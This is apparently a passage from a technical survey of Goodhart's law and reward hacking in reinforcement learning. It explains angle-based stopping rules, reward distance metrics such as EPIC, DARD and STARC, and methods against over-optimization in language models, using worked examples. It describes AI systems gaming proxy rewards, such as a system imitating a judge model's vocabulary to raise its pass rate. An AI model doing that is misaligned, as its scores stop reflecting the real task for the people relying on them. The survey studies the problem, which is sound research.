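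The bound also applies to a plausible set if the proxy is close to every member. It is weak when the members disagree substantially. Returns under (2, 1, 2) differ from those under (1, 1, 3) by up to 1, so a switch that raises the proxy return could lower that person's true return by almost 2. For example, switching from the kitchen to the attic, plus the bedroom 1% of the time, raises the proxy return from 2 to 2.01 and lowers the true return from 3 to 1.01.

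Small errors can also add up over a long task. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves bounds for agents with a faulty model of their environment, where δ is the largest error in the probability of any set of next states. With rewards between 0 and 1, the largest reversal possible under its simplest bound grows roughly as 100δ at a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and 10,000δ at γ = 0.99. Errors in the reward accumulate more slowly. By the same definition, a reversal of size ε requires a gap of more than ε under both the proxy and true rewards. If each step's proxy reward is within η of the true one, no reversal can be larger than η/(1 − γ), which is 10η at γ = 0.9 and 100η at γ = 0.99.

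Any such tolerance brings back the problem of scale, because multiplying a reward by ten turns a loss of 0.1 into a loss of 1. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) notes that the gap between proxy return and true return is likewise meaningful only if both have a declared common scale. It also distinguishes among the largest gap across all available policies, the gap that optimization actually reaches, and the largest fall in true return during training. In one case, a revised prompt raised the pass rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the judge model's vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. If that precision is the true return, the revision was not a hack under the pair definition at any tolerance, because the true return did not fall.

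## Angle bounds on Goodhart's law

Multiplying a reward by ten doesn't change its direction, so the angle between two rewards is the same on any scale. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses this angle to define a set of plausible true rewards without putting them on a common scale. The paper assumes the true reward lies within a known angle θ of the proxy, and works out how far training can raise the proxy return before the return under some reward in that set begins to fall.

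Goodhart's law is the informal principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In reinforcement learning, it describes a familiar pattern where, as training raises the proxy return, the true return rises for a while and then drops.

The rewards within θ of the proxy form a cone with the proxy as its axis. Unless all occupancy measures lie on one line, the cone contains rewards that are neither trivial nor equivalent to the proxy, however small θ is. If policies can also randomize freely, the theorem of Skalse and colleagues implies that the proxy is hackable for some reward in the cone. Karwowski and colleagues avoid this problem by judging single switches between policies instead of whole rewards. Many of the switches that raise the proxy's return are harmless under every reward in the cone, even when the proxy is hackable for some reward in it.

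### The projected angle

The equivalent rewards (1, 0, 0) and (11, 10, 10) from the discussion of norms are 52° apart. We remove such differences by projecting each reward onto the directions in which a change of policy can move the occupancy measure. With a single prompt, the projection again subtracts the average reward, so both rewards become (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). The projected angle is the angle between the projected rewards, here 0°.

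For non-trivial rewards, the projected angle is zero exactly when two rewards order all policies alike, if we project onto only the directions between occupancy measures, as above. Karwowski and colleagues state this equivalence, but their definition of the projection is slightly too loose for it because they project onto the whole space that the occupancy measures span. In the example, the deterministic policies have the occupancy measures (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which span all three dimensions, so their projection would leave the two equivalent rewards 52° apart.

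We can describe the cleaning robot's policy by three probabilities, one for cleaning each room. The polytope is a cube, with the eight deterministic policies at its corners. The policy can change in any direction inside the cube, so projection leaves the rewards unchanged. The narrowest cone around the proxy (4, 2, 4) that contains both people's rewards, (3, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3), has θ = 25.2°.

### Why the true return rises and then falls

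Karwowski and colleagues model training as steepest ascent, which always moves in the available direction that raises the proxy return fastest per unit of distance in the polytope. Suppose the robot initially cleans each room with probability 0.5 and trains on the proxy (4, 2, 4). Someone is sleeping in the bedroom, so the true reward is (4, −0.5, 4), which is at an angle of 24.5° to the proxy.

| | Attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy return | True return |
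|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 5 | 3.75 |
| first boundary | 1, 0.75, 1 | 9.5 | 7.625 |
| end | 1, 1, 1 | 10 | 7.5 |

At first no constraint limits the robot, so it moves straight along the proxy, raising the three probabilities in the ratio 4 : 2 : 4. This raises the return under every true reward less than 90° from the proxy. The attic and kitchen probabilities reach 1 when the bedroom probability is 0.75. After that, the robot can raise the proxy return only by cleaning the bedroom more often, which lowers the true return.

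The same thing happens in any polytope. When the path meets a face, it continues along the projection of the proxy's direction onto that face, at an angle to the proxy. The true return can fall only if this angle and the angle between the proxy and the true reward add up to more than 90°. On the last stretch, only the bedroom is cleaned more often, which is a direction 70.5° from the proxy, so the true return cannot fall there if the true reward is within 19.5° of the proxy. If the true reward is farther away, the return may fall or rise. The two people's rewards are 25.2° from the proxy, and their returns rise because both people want the bedroom clean.

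The risk grows as training continues. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along steepest ascent. In the example, it is 6 on the first stretch and 2 on the last. If one stretch were steeper than the one before it, a straight line from the start of the earlier stretch to the end of the later one would also be steeper than the earlier stretch. The polytope is convex, so it contains that line, and steepest ascent would have taken it. The angle between the path and the proxy therefore grows, and more of the rewards in the cone can fall.

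### A test for single switches

Let d = F(π′) − F(π) be the change in occupancy measure when we switch from π to π′, and let P be the projected proxy. Write |d| and |P| for their lengths. The first theorem of Karwowski and colleagues says that the switch lowers the return under no reward within θ of the proxy if and only if

P · d / |d| ≥ sin θ × |P|.

The left side is the proxy gain per unit of change in the occupancy measure. The proof needs only angles:

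1. Let α be the angle between d and P. Then P · d = |P| |d| cos α, so the condition says cos α ≥ sin θ, which means α ≤ 90° − θ.
2. A switch lowers the return under a reward exactly when the reward is more than 90° from d.
3. A reward in the cone is at most θ from P, and so at most α + θ from d. If α + θ is 90° or less, no reward in the cone loses.
4. If α + θ is more than 90°, tilt P by θ directly away from d. The tilted reward is still in the cone, but it is more than 90° from d, so it loses.

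The printed theorem allows θ up to 180°, but the test works only up to 90°. Above 90°, no switch is safe for every reward in the cone. At θ = 150°, for example, the sine is 0.5, so a switch straight along the proxy would pass the test even though it lowers the return under a reward 150° from the proxy.

For the proxy (4, 2, 4), |P| is 6, and for θ = 25.2°, sin θ is 0.426. Dividing both sides of the test by |P| gives a score that must be at least 0.426.

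| Switch | Proxy gain | Length of d | Score | Safe for the whole cone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing → attic | 4 | 1 | 0.667 | yes |
| nothing → all three | 10 | 1.73 | 0.962 | yes |
| nothing → bedroom | 2 | 1 | 0.333 | no |
| bedroom → attic | 2 | 1.41 | 0.236 | no |
| kitchen → attic and bedroom | 2 | 1.73 | 0.192 | no |

Of the 26 switches between deterministic policies that raise the proxy return, 16 pass. Of the ten that fail, only the switches from the kitchen to the other two rooms and from the attic to the other two rooms would lower either person's return. The other eight fail because the cone includes rewards that neither person has, such as (4, −0.5, 4). A cone is a reasonable way to describe uncertainty about one true reward, but it describes two known people's rewards imprecisely.

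If two switches in a row are each safe, the overall switch is safe too. But an overall switch can be safe even when one of its steps isn't. Going from the 50% policy to cleaning everything passes the test with a score of 0.962, although the last stretch, more bedroom cleaning, fails. The robot ends up better than it started under every reward in the cone, but under some of them it was doing better before the last stretch. So we can apply the test once, to the start and end of training, to check for harm relative to the reference policy, or at every step to detect when training starts to make the policy worse under some reward in the cone.

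The test is hard to pass in large environments. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, most directions are nearly perpendicular to the proxy, and a randomly chosen direction passes only about 0.3% of the time, even for a cone of 5°. Steepest ascent does much better, at least until it reaches the boundaries.

### When to stop training

The stopping rule is therefore to stop before the first step that fails the test. In the room example, the first stretch runs along the proxy and scores 1, while the last scores 0.333, so training stops at probabilities of 1, 0.75 and 1. This protects anyone with the reward (4, −0.5, 4), but the two people who actually live in the house each get 4.75 instead of 5.

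Karwowski and colleagues assume that the training method is concave, meaning the proxy gain per unit of change never increases along the path. Steepest ascent satisfies this exactly, and they expect most training methods to satisfy it roughly. Concavity ensures that once one step fails the stopping rule's test, all later steps fail too. If the method isn't concave, a later step might pass, so the rule may stop too early, but the steps already taken are still safe.

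The loop in the published algorithm continues while the gain per unit of change is at most sin θ × |P|, but the inequality should be reversed to "at least". A first step straight along the proxy violates the printed condition for any θ below 90°, so training would never begin. The formal statement of the stopping rule also sets the length of the candidate rewards to θ, an angle, while the explanation beneath it uses an arbitrary length m. Both misprints appear in the preprint by Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) and in the conference version. The rule is correct in the team's Alignment Forum post, also titled *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*.

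One further claim by Karwowski and colleagues does not hold in general. They state that, of all the policies on the path, the stopping point has the highest worst-case return over rewards of equal length in the cone. Suppose the robot starts by cleaning the attic and kitchen 90% of the time and the bedroom 10%. The rule stops when the robot always cleans the attic and kitchen and cleans the bedroom 15% of the time. With all rewards scaled to length 6, the worst return in the cone is 6.66 there and 7.84 if the robot goes on to clean everything. The next step lowers the return under some reward, but that return was already high. The reward with the lowest return gives weight to cleaning the bedroom, so its return rises. In this example, the claim becomes true if we compare improvements over the starting policy instead of returns.

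Karwowski and colleagues sketch a way to continue after stopping. Whenever a step fails, the procedure gets a better proxy and a smaller angle bound from an expensive but reliable source. They prove that it reaches the best policy for the true reward if the angle bound shrinks to zero. In the house example, the robot would stop at 0.75 and ask whether either person objects to a clean bedroom. Neither does, so it could continue.

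#### The best policy for the whole cone

The stopping rule only chooses among the policies that training happens to pass through. Karwowski and colleagues also characterize the maximin policy, whose worst return over the cone is highest, with all rewards scaled to the length of the proxy. It maximizes

J_P(π) − tan θ × |P| × (length of the part of F(π) perpendicular to P).

The penalty grows with how far the policy moves perpendicular to the proxy's direction, because the rewards in the cone differ from the proxy only in how they score perpendicular movement. The worst return in the cone is cos θ times this objective. This worst return is a minimum of linear functions, so it is concave and any local maximum is global.

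| Attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy return | Perpendicular length | Objective | Worst return in the cone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 8.14 |
| 1, 0.75, 1 | 9.5 | 0.24 | 8.83 | 7.99 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 10 | 0.47 | 8.67 | 7.84 |

The maximin policy cleans the bedroom half the time, but this depends on treating "clean nothing" as zero for everyone. If we instead maximize the worst improvement over the 50% starting policy, the best probabilities are 1, 0.75 and 1, the same ones the stopping rule reaches. Using angles removes the need for a common scale, but maximizing a worst-case return still requires a common zero, as it did for the cautious agents of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

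#### How much stopping can cost

Karwowski and colleagues bound the true return that remains out of reach when training stops at a policy π. For rewards of length 1, the shortfall from the best possible true return is at most

(the largest distance between any two points of the polytope) − |F(π) − F(π₀)| × cos θ,

where π₀ is the starting policy. The first term limits how much there was to gain, and the second estimates how much training has gained already.

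The bound is loose. In the room example, it allows a shortfall of about 3.5 out of a maximum return of 5 for each of the two people, but the actual shortfall is 0.25. The proof also treats all movement as parallel to the proxy, which is correct only until the path first meets a boundary.

### The experiments

Karwowski and colleagues generated many small environments to see how often true return rises and then falls. These were grid worlds, grids with a cliff along one edge, trees, and environments with random transitions and up to 512 states. In each environment, they drew two random rewards, used the first as the true reward, and built ten proxies at intervals between the two. They varied the strength of optimization in two ways, by giving the policy different amounts of reward for randomness and by making it choose better actions with exponentially higher probability.

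In 19.3% of the 30,400 data points, the true return dropped, ending below its highest point. That share depends on the experiment's choice of proxies, which ranged from nearly perfect to unrelated, so it doesn't measure how common the problem is among proxies that people write or learn. Across runs, proxies farther from the true reward led to larger drops and earlier peaks in true return. Drops were smaller when γ was low, and the number of states made no significant difference.

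The stopping rule eliminated the drop in every case. The experimenters knew both rewards, so they could give the rule the correct angle. They lost 320 data points to numerical instability. The next table shows how much true return was lost by using the rule, with ranges where the two ways of varying optimization gave different results.

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| cliff | 44% | 42–44% |
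| grid world, rewards along a path | 41% | 36–37% |
| grid world, reward at the end | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| tree | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |

These are large losses to accept for avoiding a drop that mostly would not have happened. Even among the runs that did have a drop, the line Karwowski and colleagues fitted to their results implies that early stopping gives a net benefit, on average, only when the drop exceeds about 21% of the range of true returns. This threshold is rough because the line fits poorly, explaining 23% of the variation. They recommend the method for cases where avoiding a decline matters more than performance, which seems right.

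### When nobody knows the angle

The guarantee requires θ to be at least as large as the real angle. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that if θ is smaller, the result can be as bad as training without a stopping rule. They suggest estimating θ from the learning method and the amount of data, or from expert judgments of the true reward.

An estimate may have to be very accurate. Suppose a language model can give 10,000 responses to a prompt. Half are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of −1. The proxy matches the true reward on every response except one bad one, to which it assigns 10. The projected angle between the two rewards is only 6.3°. Starting from equal probabilities, steepest ascent first removes the other 4,999 bad responses, and the true return rises from 0 to 0.998. It then moves all the probability to the overrated response, and the true return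 falls to −1.

That last stretch scores 0.0896 on the test, so the rule stops in time when θ = 6.3° (sine 0.109), and the language model is nearly perfect, but the rule lets training run to the end when θ = 5° (sine 0.087). An expert who checked 1,000 responses at random would miss the overrated one 90% of the time and then conclude that the angle was zero.

One commenter on the forum post argues that Goodhart's law "is about generalization, not approximation". In the commenter's example, the British offered a reward for dead snakes, which led people to farm snakes. Dead snakes were a decent measure of what the British wanted until the farms existed, and after that had nothing to do with it. The 10,000 responses suggest a partial reply, which is that a small angle allows the proxy to fail completely in a narrow region, and the stopping rule catches the failure if the angle is right. But people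 usually estimate the angle from cases outside that region, so the objection fully applies to the estimate.

The harm also depends on where the error occurs, which the angle does not capture. If the proxy had instead given −10 to one of the good responses, the angle would still be 6.3°, but training to the end would do no harm, because 4,999 good responses remain. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds the same asymmetry in language-model training. It reports that over-optimization comes mainly from errors among high-reward responses, and that a reward model that ranks the best responses correctly is good enough. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes related results in which pushing the proxy higher eventually makes the true goal worse if the proxy's extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the true goal. Ordinary samples contain few extreme cases, so it is hard to tell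 from them whether this condition holds.

Sometimes the feedback provides no useful bound. For example, comparisons of single rooms cannot determine whether a constant has been added to all three rooms' rewards, and adding a large negative constant to (1, 1.5, 2) turns it by almost 165°. A cone that covers this feasible set is wider than 90°, so no switch is safe for every reward in the set. Any smaller θ relies on an assumption about the constant that the comparisons do not support.

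### Language models

The theory doesn't carry over directly to language models. The occupancy measure has an entry for every possible response, and the projected angle weights them all equally, so it mostly measures how well the proxy and true rewards agree on gibberish. Computing the measure also takes a lot of computation, even in moderately sized environments. Another commenter on the forum post notes that training a language model is probably very unlike steepest ascent in the polytope, because training adjusts the model's parameters rather than the probabilities themselves.

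Other work also considers a peak in true return but measures optimization differently. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies methods that leave the language model unchanged and use the proxy to select among its responses. It proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true return has at most one turning point as selection becomes stronger. There is then a single best selection strength, but finding it requires information about the true reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a faulty proxy does more damage as its error grows and as the penalty for leaving the reference policy weakens.

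Early stopping can also be hard in practice. Direct preference optimization trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) says early stopping is not an option for this method because developers can't monitor response quality during training. The obvious substitute, selecting a version of the model by its loss on held-out comparisons, gave a worse version, and higher loss tended to go with better responses.

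*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also uses directions, but of parameter updates rather than rewards. Training runs that ended in reward hacking changed direction much more than clean runs. Restricting updates to the directions found in clean runs delayed the hacking on mathematical problems. The method assumes that someone can identify clean runs, and it offers no guarantee over a set of rewards.

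#### A ball of reward models

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the test for single switches. Its reward model represents each response as a feature vector h and scores it as w · h plus a constant. During training, the language model writes several responses to a prompt. A response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, which equals w · (h − h̄), where h̄ is the group's average feature vector. On its own, each response's update makes that response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so the sign of the advantage determines whether training moves the right way.

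The plausible set consists of all weight vectors within a distance ε of w. Changing w by at most ε changes the advantage by at most ε × |h − h̄|, so the sign stays the same throughout the set if

|advantage| / |h − h̄| > ε.

Except at equality, this is Karwowski and colleagues' test with features in place of occupancy measures. The two conditions coincide when ε = |w| sin θ, because a ball of that radius around w just touches the sides of the cone. The left side of the inequality is the size of the smallest change in w that could flip the sign, which Ono and colleagues call the certified sign-preservation radius.

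Their method multiplies each response's advantage by 1 − ε/radius instead of stopping. A response with an advantage of 0.6 and a feature distance of 2 has a radius of 0.6/2 = 0.3. With ε = 0.1, the response keeps two thirds of its influence. With ε = 0.45, the multiplier is −0.5, so training lowers the response's probability instead of raising it.

Ono and colleagues tested the method on summarization and instruction-following, using a larger model's judgments as the true reward. On summarization with the language model Pythia 1B, responses beat human-written summaries 60% of the time, compared with 21% for the same training without the multiplier. The method had the highest win rate in five of six settings. Its final true reward was also higher than the peak true reward of ordinary training, so it did better than perfect early stopping would have. Reweighting can remove the doubtful part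 of an update and keep the rest, whereas stopping early loses both.

The derivation varies only the final weights w and treats the features as correct. When Ono and colleagues perturbed the whole reward model, responses with a larger radius still kept their sign more often, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The method doesn't replace the penalty for leaving the reference policy, since the true reward collapsed with or without the multiplier when that penalty was very weak.

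The size of the plausible set is again the weak point. In the simulation by Aouad and colleagues, the fitted reward was 63° from the population's mean reward, also in a space of features. To cover an error that large, ε would have to be 89% of the length of w, and only responses that differ from the average almost exactly along w would pass. Ono and colleagues choose ε without estimating the reward model's error. They set it in each batch so that a fixed share of the responses fails the test, and they tune that share using the true reward. The same share fails however accurate the reward model is, so passing the test does not certify that an update is safe under the true reward.

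## Distances between rewards as the size of the set

Ono and colleagues' plausible set is a ball around the fitted weights. We can build a similar ball of whole reward functions around the proxy P by choosing a distance D and a radius δ, and counting every reward R with D(P, R) ≤ δ as plausible. The radius then sets the size of the set. But it is meaningful only if training on P loses little reward as measured by nearby reward functions and may lose a lot as measured by distant ones.

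### Why Euclidean distance fails

Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, doesn't have this property. In the room example, (40, 20, 40) is 54 away from the proxy (4, 2, 4), although both rank all policies identically. The person's reward (3, 1, 1) is only 3.3 away but ranks some policies in the opposite order. If we shrink the proxy to (0.04, 0.02, 0.04), its negative is just 0.12 away. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that, for any non-trivial reward, scaling can put two equivalent rewards arbitrarily far apart and two opposite rewards arbitrarily close together.

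A useful distance should therefore be zero between equivalent rewards. That makes it a pseudometric instead of a true metric, which is zero only between identical objects. A pseudometric must still be symmetric and satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that the distance between two rewards is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

### EPIC

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed a pseudometric called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which compares two rewards without training a policy on either.

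EPIC begins by removing any potential shaping γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s when we draw the action and the next state at random from fixed distributions, and let M be the average of m over all states. The canonical version of R is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM.

Raising Φ(s) by 1 lowers every reward for leaving s by 1. It also lowers m(s) by 1, apart from a constant, so subtracting m(s) cancels the change. The γm(s′) term cancels the corresponding change for the next state, and the γM term removes the leftover constant.

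Suppose a robot moves between its dock and the kitchen, γ is 0.9, and the reward is 1 whenever the robot's next location is the kitchen. Shaping this reward with Φ = 10 for the kitchen and 0 for the dock makes it look very different, but both versions have the same canonical form.

| Move | Reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| dock → dock | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| dock → kitchen | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
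| kitchen → dock | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| kitchen → kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

EPIC then computes the Pearson distance between the canonical rewards, √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is their correlation over a chosen distribution of transitions. The distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, 0.707 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so the distance stays the same. In the table, the original and shaped rewards have a correlation of 0.71 and a Pearson distance of 0.38, which falls to 0 after the canonical step.

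For a language model that answers each prompt once, γ is effectively zero, and the canonical step subtracts each prompt's average reward. The EPIC distance then measures how well two reward models' scores correlate within prompts.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits regret. If a policy is optimal for one reward, its regret under another reward R is at most

16K × ‖R‖ × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ),

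where ‖R‖ is the length of R as a vector. K is the largest factor by which the optimal policies of the two rewards favor any transition compared with the distribution we used to measure the distance. Training can find transitions that were rare in the measurement, and K is the price of that.

The bound is loose. Every return under R lies between −‖R‖/(1 − γ) and ‖R‖/(1 − γ), so regret can never exceed 2‖R‖/(1 − γ), and the theorem improves on this only when the distance is below 1/(8K). The distance was still informative in a simulated maze, where Gleave and colleagues found that a reward learned from preference comparisons was at most 0.1 from the true reward, and a policy trained on it did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. Two rewards learned from demonstrations were between 0.4 and 0.93 away, and policies trained on them did far worse.

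#### DARD

EPIC computes m(s) by pairing states at random, so it evaluates the reward on impossible transitions, such as a robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward has arbitrary values on these transitions because its training data contain nothing similar. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which replaces the random next states with ones predicted by a model of the environment.

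In a simulation where an agent dodges bouncing balls, a policy trained on a learned reward model did at least as well as one trained on the true reward. But the model's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.69, while its DARD distance was 0.03. With a simulated robot arm, EPIC ranked two learned rewards in the wrong order, placing one whose policy earned 33 closer to the true reward than one whose policy earned 82.

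DARD assumes the environment stays the same after training. Wulfe and colleagues found that it works poorly when neighbouring transitions all have nearly equal rewards, because noise in the reward model then dominates the comparison. They prove no bound on regret.

### STARC

Standardised Reward Comparison, or STARC, is a whole family of pseudometrics for a fixed environment. We compute a STARC distance as follows:

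1. Canonicalize each reward with a linear map that removes both potential shaping and redistribution over next states. EPIC and DARD aim to remove only shaping.
2. Normalize by dividing the result by its size, unless it is zero. This removes positive scaling.
3. Measure the distance between the two normalized rewards.

These three kinds of change are exactly the ones that preserve the order of all policies, so the STARC distance between two rewards is zero if and only if they order all policies the same way.

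The map, the measure of size and the final distance can each vary. One canonical map, value-adjusted levelling, takes any fixed policy and replaces each action's reward with how much better the action is than what the policy earns on average from the same state. Developers can estimate this map wherever they can run reinforcement learning. For theory, Skalse and Abate use a standard version that replaces each reward with the shortest vector that differs from it only by shaping and redistribution, divides that vector by its length, and takes half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

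In the room example, canonicalization leaves the rewards unchanged. Dividing each reward by its length turns the proxy, (4, 2, 4), into (0.67, 0.33, 0.67) and one person's reward, (3, 1, 1), into (0.90, 0.30, 0.30). These are 0.437 apart, and the standard STARC distance is half that, 0.218. The other person's reward, (1, 1, 3), is equally far from the proxy.

#### Soundness and completeness

Call the difference between the highest and lowest return that policies can achieve under a reward its range. A pseudometric D is **sound** if there is a constant U such that, for every proxy P, every true reward R and every switch from π to π′ that doesn't lower the proxy return,

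J_R(π) − J_R(π′) ≤ U × (range of R) × D(P, R).

This covers all such switches, including those that do not end at an optimal policy, so it bounds every hack in the sense of a hackable pair.

A pseudometric is **complete** if it meets two conditions. First, there is a positive constant L such that, for every P and R, some switch that doesn't lower the proxy return lowers the true return by at least L × (range of R) × D(P, R). Second, the distance between any two trivial rewards is zero. Soundness guarantees that a small distance means a small loss, and completeness adds the guarantee that a large distance means a large loss is possible, up to the constant L.

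Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is both sound and complete. They also prove that any two pseudometrics with both properties are equivalent up to constants, meaning that each is at most a fixed multiple of the other. Let D and D′ both be sound and complete, and let R be non-trivial. Because D is complete, some switch lowers the return under R by at least L × (range of R) × D(P, R). Because D′ is sound, the same switch lowers it by at most U′ × (range of R) × D′(P, R). So D(P, R) is at most U′/L times D′(P, R), and swapping D and D′ gives the other bound. If only R is trivial, the same argument works with P and R swapped.

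They conclude that we should not expect to improve substantially on STARC metrics. This is fair as a claim about which rewards count as close in the limit, but the constants depend on the environment and may be large. A radius of 0.1 is therefore meaningful only if we know the metric and the size of U.

#### Why EPIC is not sound

EPIC's bound multiplies the distance by the length of the reward vector, which can be very different from its range. Suppose a robot can mop with soap or plain water, and the floor dries half the time either way. The true reward is 10 if the floor dries and −10 if it doesn't, plus 1 for using soap. The proxy is the same except that it gives the extra 1 for using plain water.

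The robot can't influence the drying, so policies differ only in how often they use soap, and the two rewards rank them in opposite orders. Training on the proxy leads to the worst possible policy under the true reward. Yet the large shared terms give the two rewards a correlation of 0.995, so their EPIC distance is only 0.05. Their STARC distance is 1, the maximum. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that every environment has pairs of rewards with maximal relative loss and an EPIC distance arbitrarily close to zero.

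EPIC is not complete either. One reward might assign 1 if a mopped floor dries and 0.1 if it stays wet, while another reverses these values, and neither rewards anything else. Both give mopping a positive average value in any house, so they always rank policies alike, but their EPIC distance is positive.

Gleave and colleagues, however, designed EPIC for cases where the deployment environment is unknown. If soap did help floors dry in the next house, the terms of 10 and −10 would matter and the two rewards would largely agree. Gleave and colleagues also point out that no distance can guarantee a loss in every environment, since in some environments actions have no effect. STARC gives a stronger guarantee, but only for one environment, so we have to measure the distance again if that environment changes.

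### From distance to angle

Two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ are 2 sin(θ/2) apart. The standard STARC distance is half of that, so

distance = sin(θ/2).

In one-step settings such as the room example, and whenever transitions are deterministic, θ is the projected angle that Karwowski and colleagues use.

| Angle | Standard STARC distance |
|---|---|
| 0° (equivalent) | 0 |
| 25.2° (each person's reward and the proxy) | 0.218 |
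| 60° | 0.5 |
| 90° (orthogonal) | 0.707 |
| 180° (opposite) | 1 |

A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60° under Skalse and Abate's formula, although they describe it as nearly orthogonal. A trivial reward, under which nothing the robot does matters, is exactly 0.5 from every non-trivial reward because its normalized vector is zero. A ball with a radius of 0.5 or more therefore contains trivial rewards.

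For a smaller radius, the STARC ball around a proxy is a cone with the proxy as its axis. As before, if policies can randomize freely, the proxy is hackable for some reward in the cone, however narrow the cone is. The ball therefore doesn't rule out hacking, but it caps the loss from every switch that raises the proxy return, including switches that angle-based stopping would forbid.

#### How large the cap is

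We can work out a cap for the cleaning robot. Let p and r be the proxy and true reward, each scaled to length 1, and let d be the change in the three cleaning probabilities. If the switch doesn't lower the proxy return, then p · d ≥ 0, and

r · d = p · d + (r − p) · d ≥ −|r − p| × |d|.

The length |r − p| is twice the STARC distance, and |d| is at most √3, the length of the diagonal of the cube of policies. A reward of length 1 has a range of at least 1 on the cube. The loss is therefore at most 2√3 (about 3.46) times the product of the STARC distance and the range.

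At a distance of 0.218, the bound allows a loss of up to 76% of the range. The actual worst case for either person is 40%, which occurs, for example, when the robot switches from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning only the attic. That switch leaves the return under (4, 2, 4) unchanged and lowers the return under (1, 1, 3) from 3 to 1, out of a range of 5. The bound guarantees a loss of at most 10% only if the radius is below 0.029, an angle of 3.3°.

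The constant grows with the number of options. For a single prompt with N possible responses, where N is even, the same reasoning gives √(2N), because a reward that rates half the responses good and half bad has a very small range for its length. With 10,000 responses the constant is 141, so the cap is uninformative unless the distance is below 0.007. In the earlier example with one overrated response among 10,000, the proxy was 6.3° from the true reward, a distance of only 0.055, and training to the end lost almost the entire range, so the cap's weakness is not just slack in the proof.

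#### A floor on the loss

If the plausible set contains several people's rewards and two of them are a distance D apart, then by the triangle inequality every proxy is at least D/2 from one of the two. Completeness then guarantees a switch that doesn't lower the proxy return but lowers that person's return by at least L × D/2 of its range.

The two people in the house have rewards (3, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3), which are 50.5° apart, so any proxy is at least 25.2° from one of them. The cube of policies contains a ball of diameter 1, and within it we can choose a policy switch that leaves the proxy return unchanged but lowers the return of the person whose reward is farther from the proxy. That person loses at least sin 25.2° times the length of their reward. This minimum loss is 0.426 × 3.32 = 1.41, or 28% of their range of 5, and better data about either person cannot reduce it.

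### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues compared 223 pseudometrics built by combining different canonical maps, norms and final distances. They generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions and drew 49,152 pairs of random rewards. For each pseudometric, they calculated how strongly the distance between two rewards correlated with the regret from optimizing one instead of the other.

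The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC metric that uses value-adjusted levelling with the same norm and final distance. The STARC metric therefore explains about 73% of the variation, compared with about 61% for the other two. The STARC map beat EPIC's in 40 of 42 combinations of norm and final distance, so the advantage doesn't depend on one particular combination.

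The other choices mattered too. Using sums of absolute values in place of Euclidean lengths raised the STARC correlation to 0.873. With EPIC's map, using measures based on the largest single entry lowered the correlation from 0.778 to 0.052. The experiment considered only the regret of optimal policies, whereas soundness covers all switches between policies. The rewards were also drawn at random, and the differences between them may not resemble those between a learned reward and what people want.

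### Measuring the radius

A high correlation with regret is enough for choosing the better of two proxies, but the radius of a plausible set has to be right in absolute terms. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues tried this in Reacher, the simulated robot arm that Wulfe and colleagues also used. They compared four rewards with the true one, estimating the distances from samples because exact calculation is impossible in Reacher. The table shows their estimates, which run from 0 to 2, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

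| Reward | Actual distance | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| true reward with random shaping | 0 | 0.45 |
| true reward plus a lesser second target | small | 0.63 |
| random | about 0.71 | 0.69 |
| negative of the true reward | 1 | 0.85 |

The estimates put the rewards in the right order. The first reward is equivalent to the true one, but its estimated distance was about 0.9 on the original scale, or an angle of 53°. A developer who used this estimate as a radius would have to guard against a huge set of rewards even though the proxy was perfect. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues attribute the error to sampling noise, which adds up because the calculation sums absolute values. Noise also weakens any correlation, which would explain why the estimated distance to the opposite reward was too small.

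Estimates can also be far too small. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for their maze, which equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it pays more than the goal. Its estimated EPIC distance from the true reward depended on who explored the maze:

- 0.017 with transitions from a policy that moves at random
- 0.00005 with transitions from an expert, who heads straight for the goal
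- 0.397 with transitions from a mixture of the two

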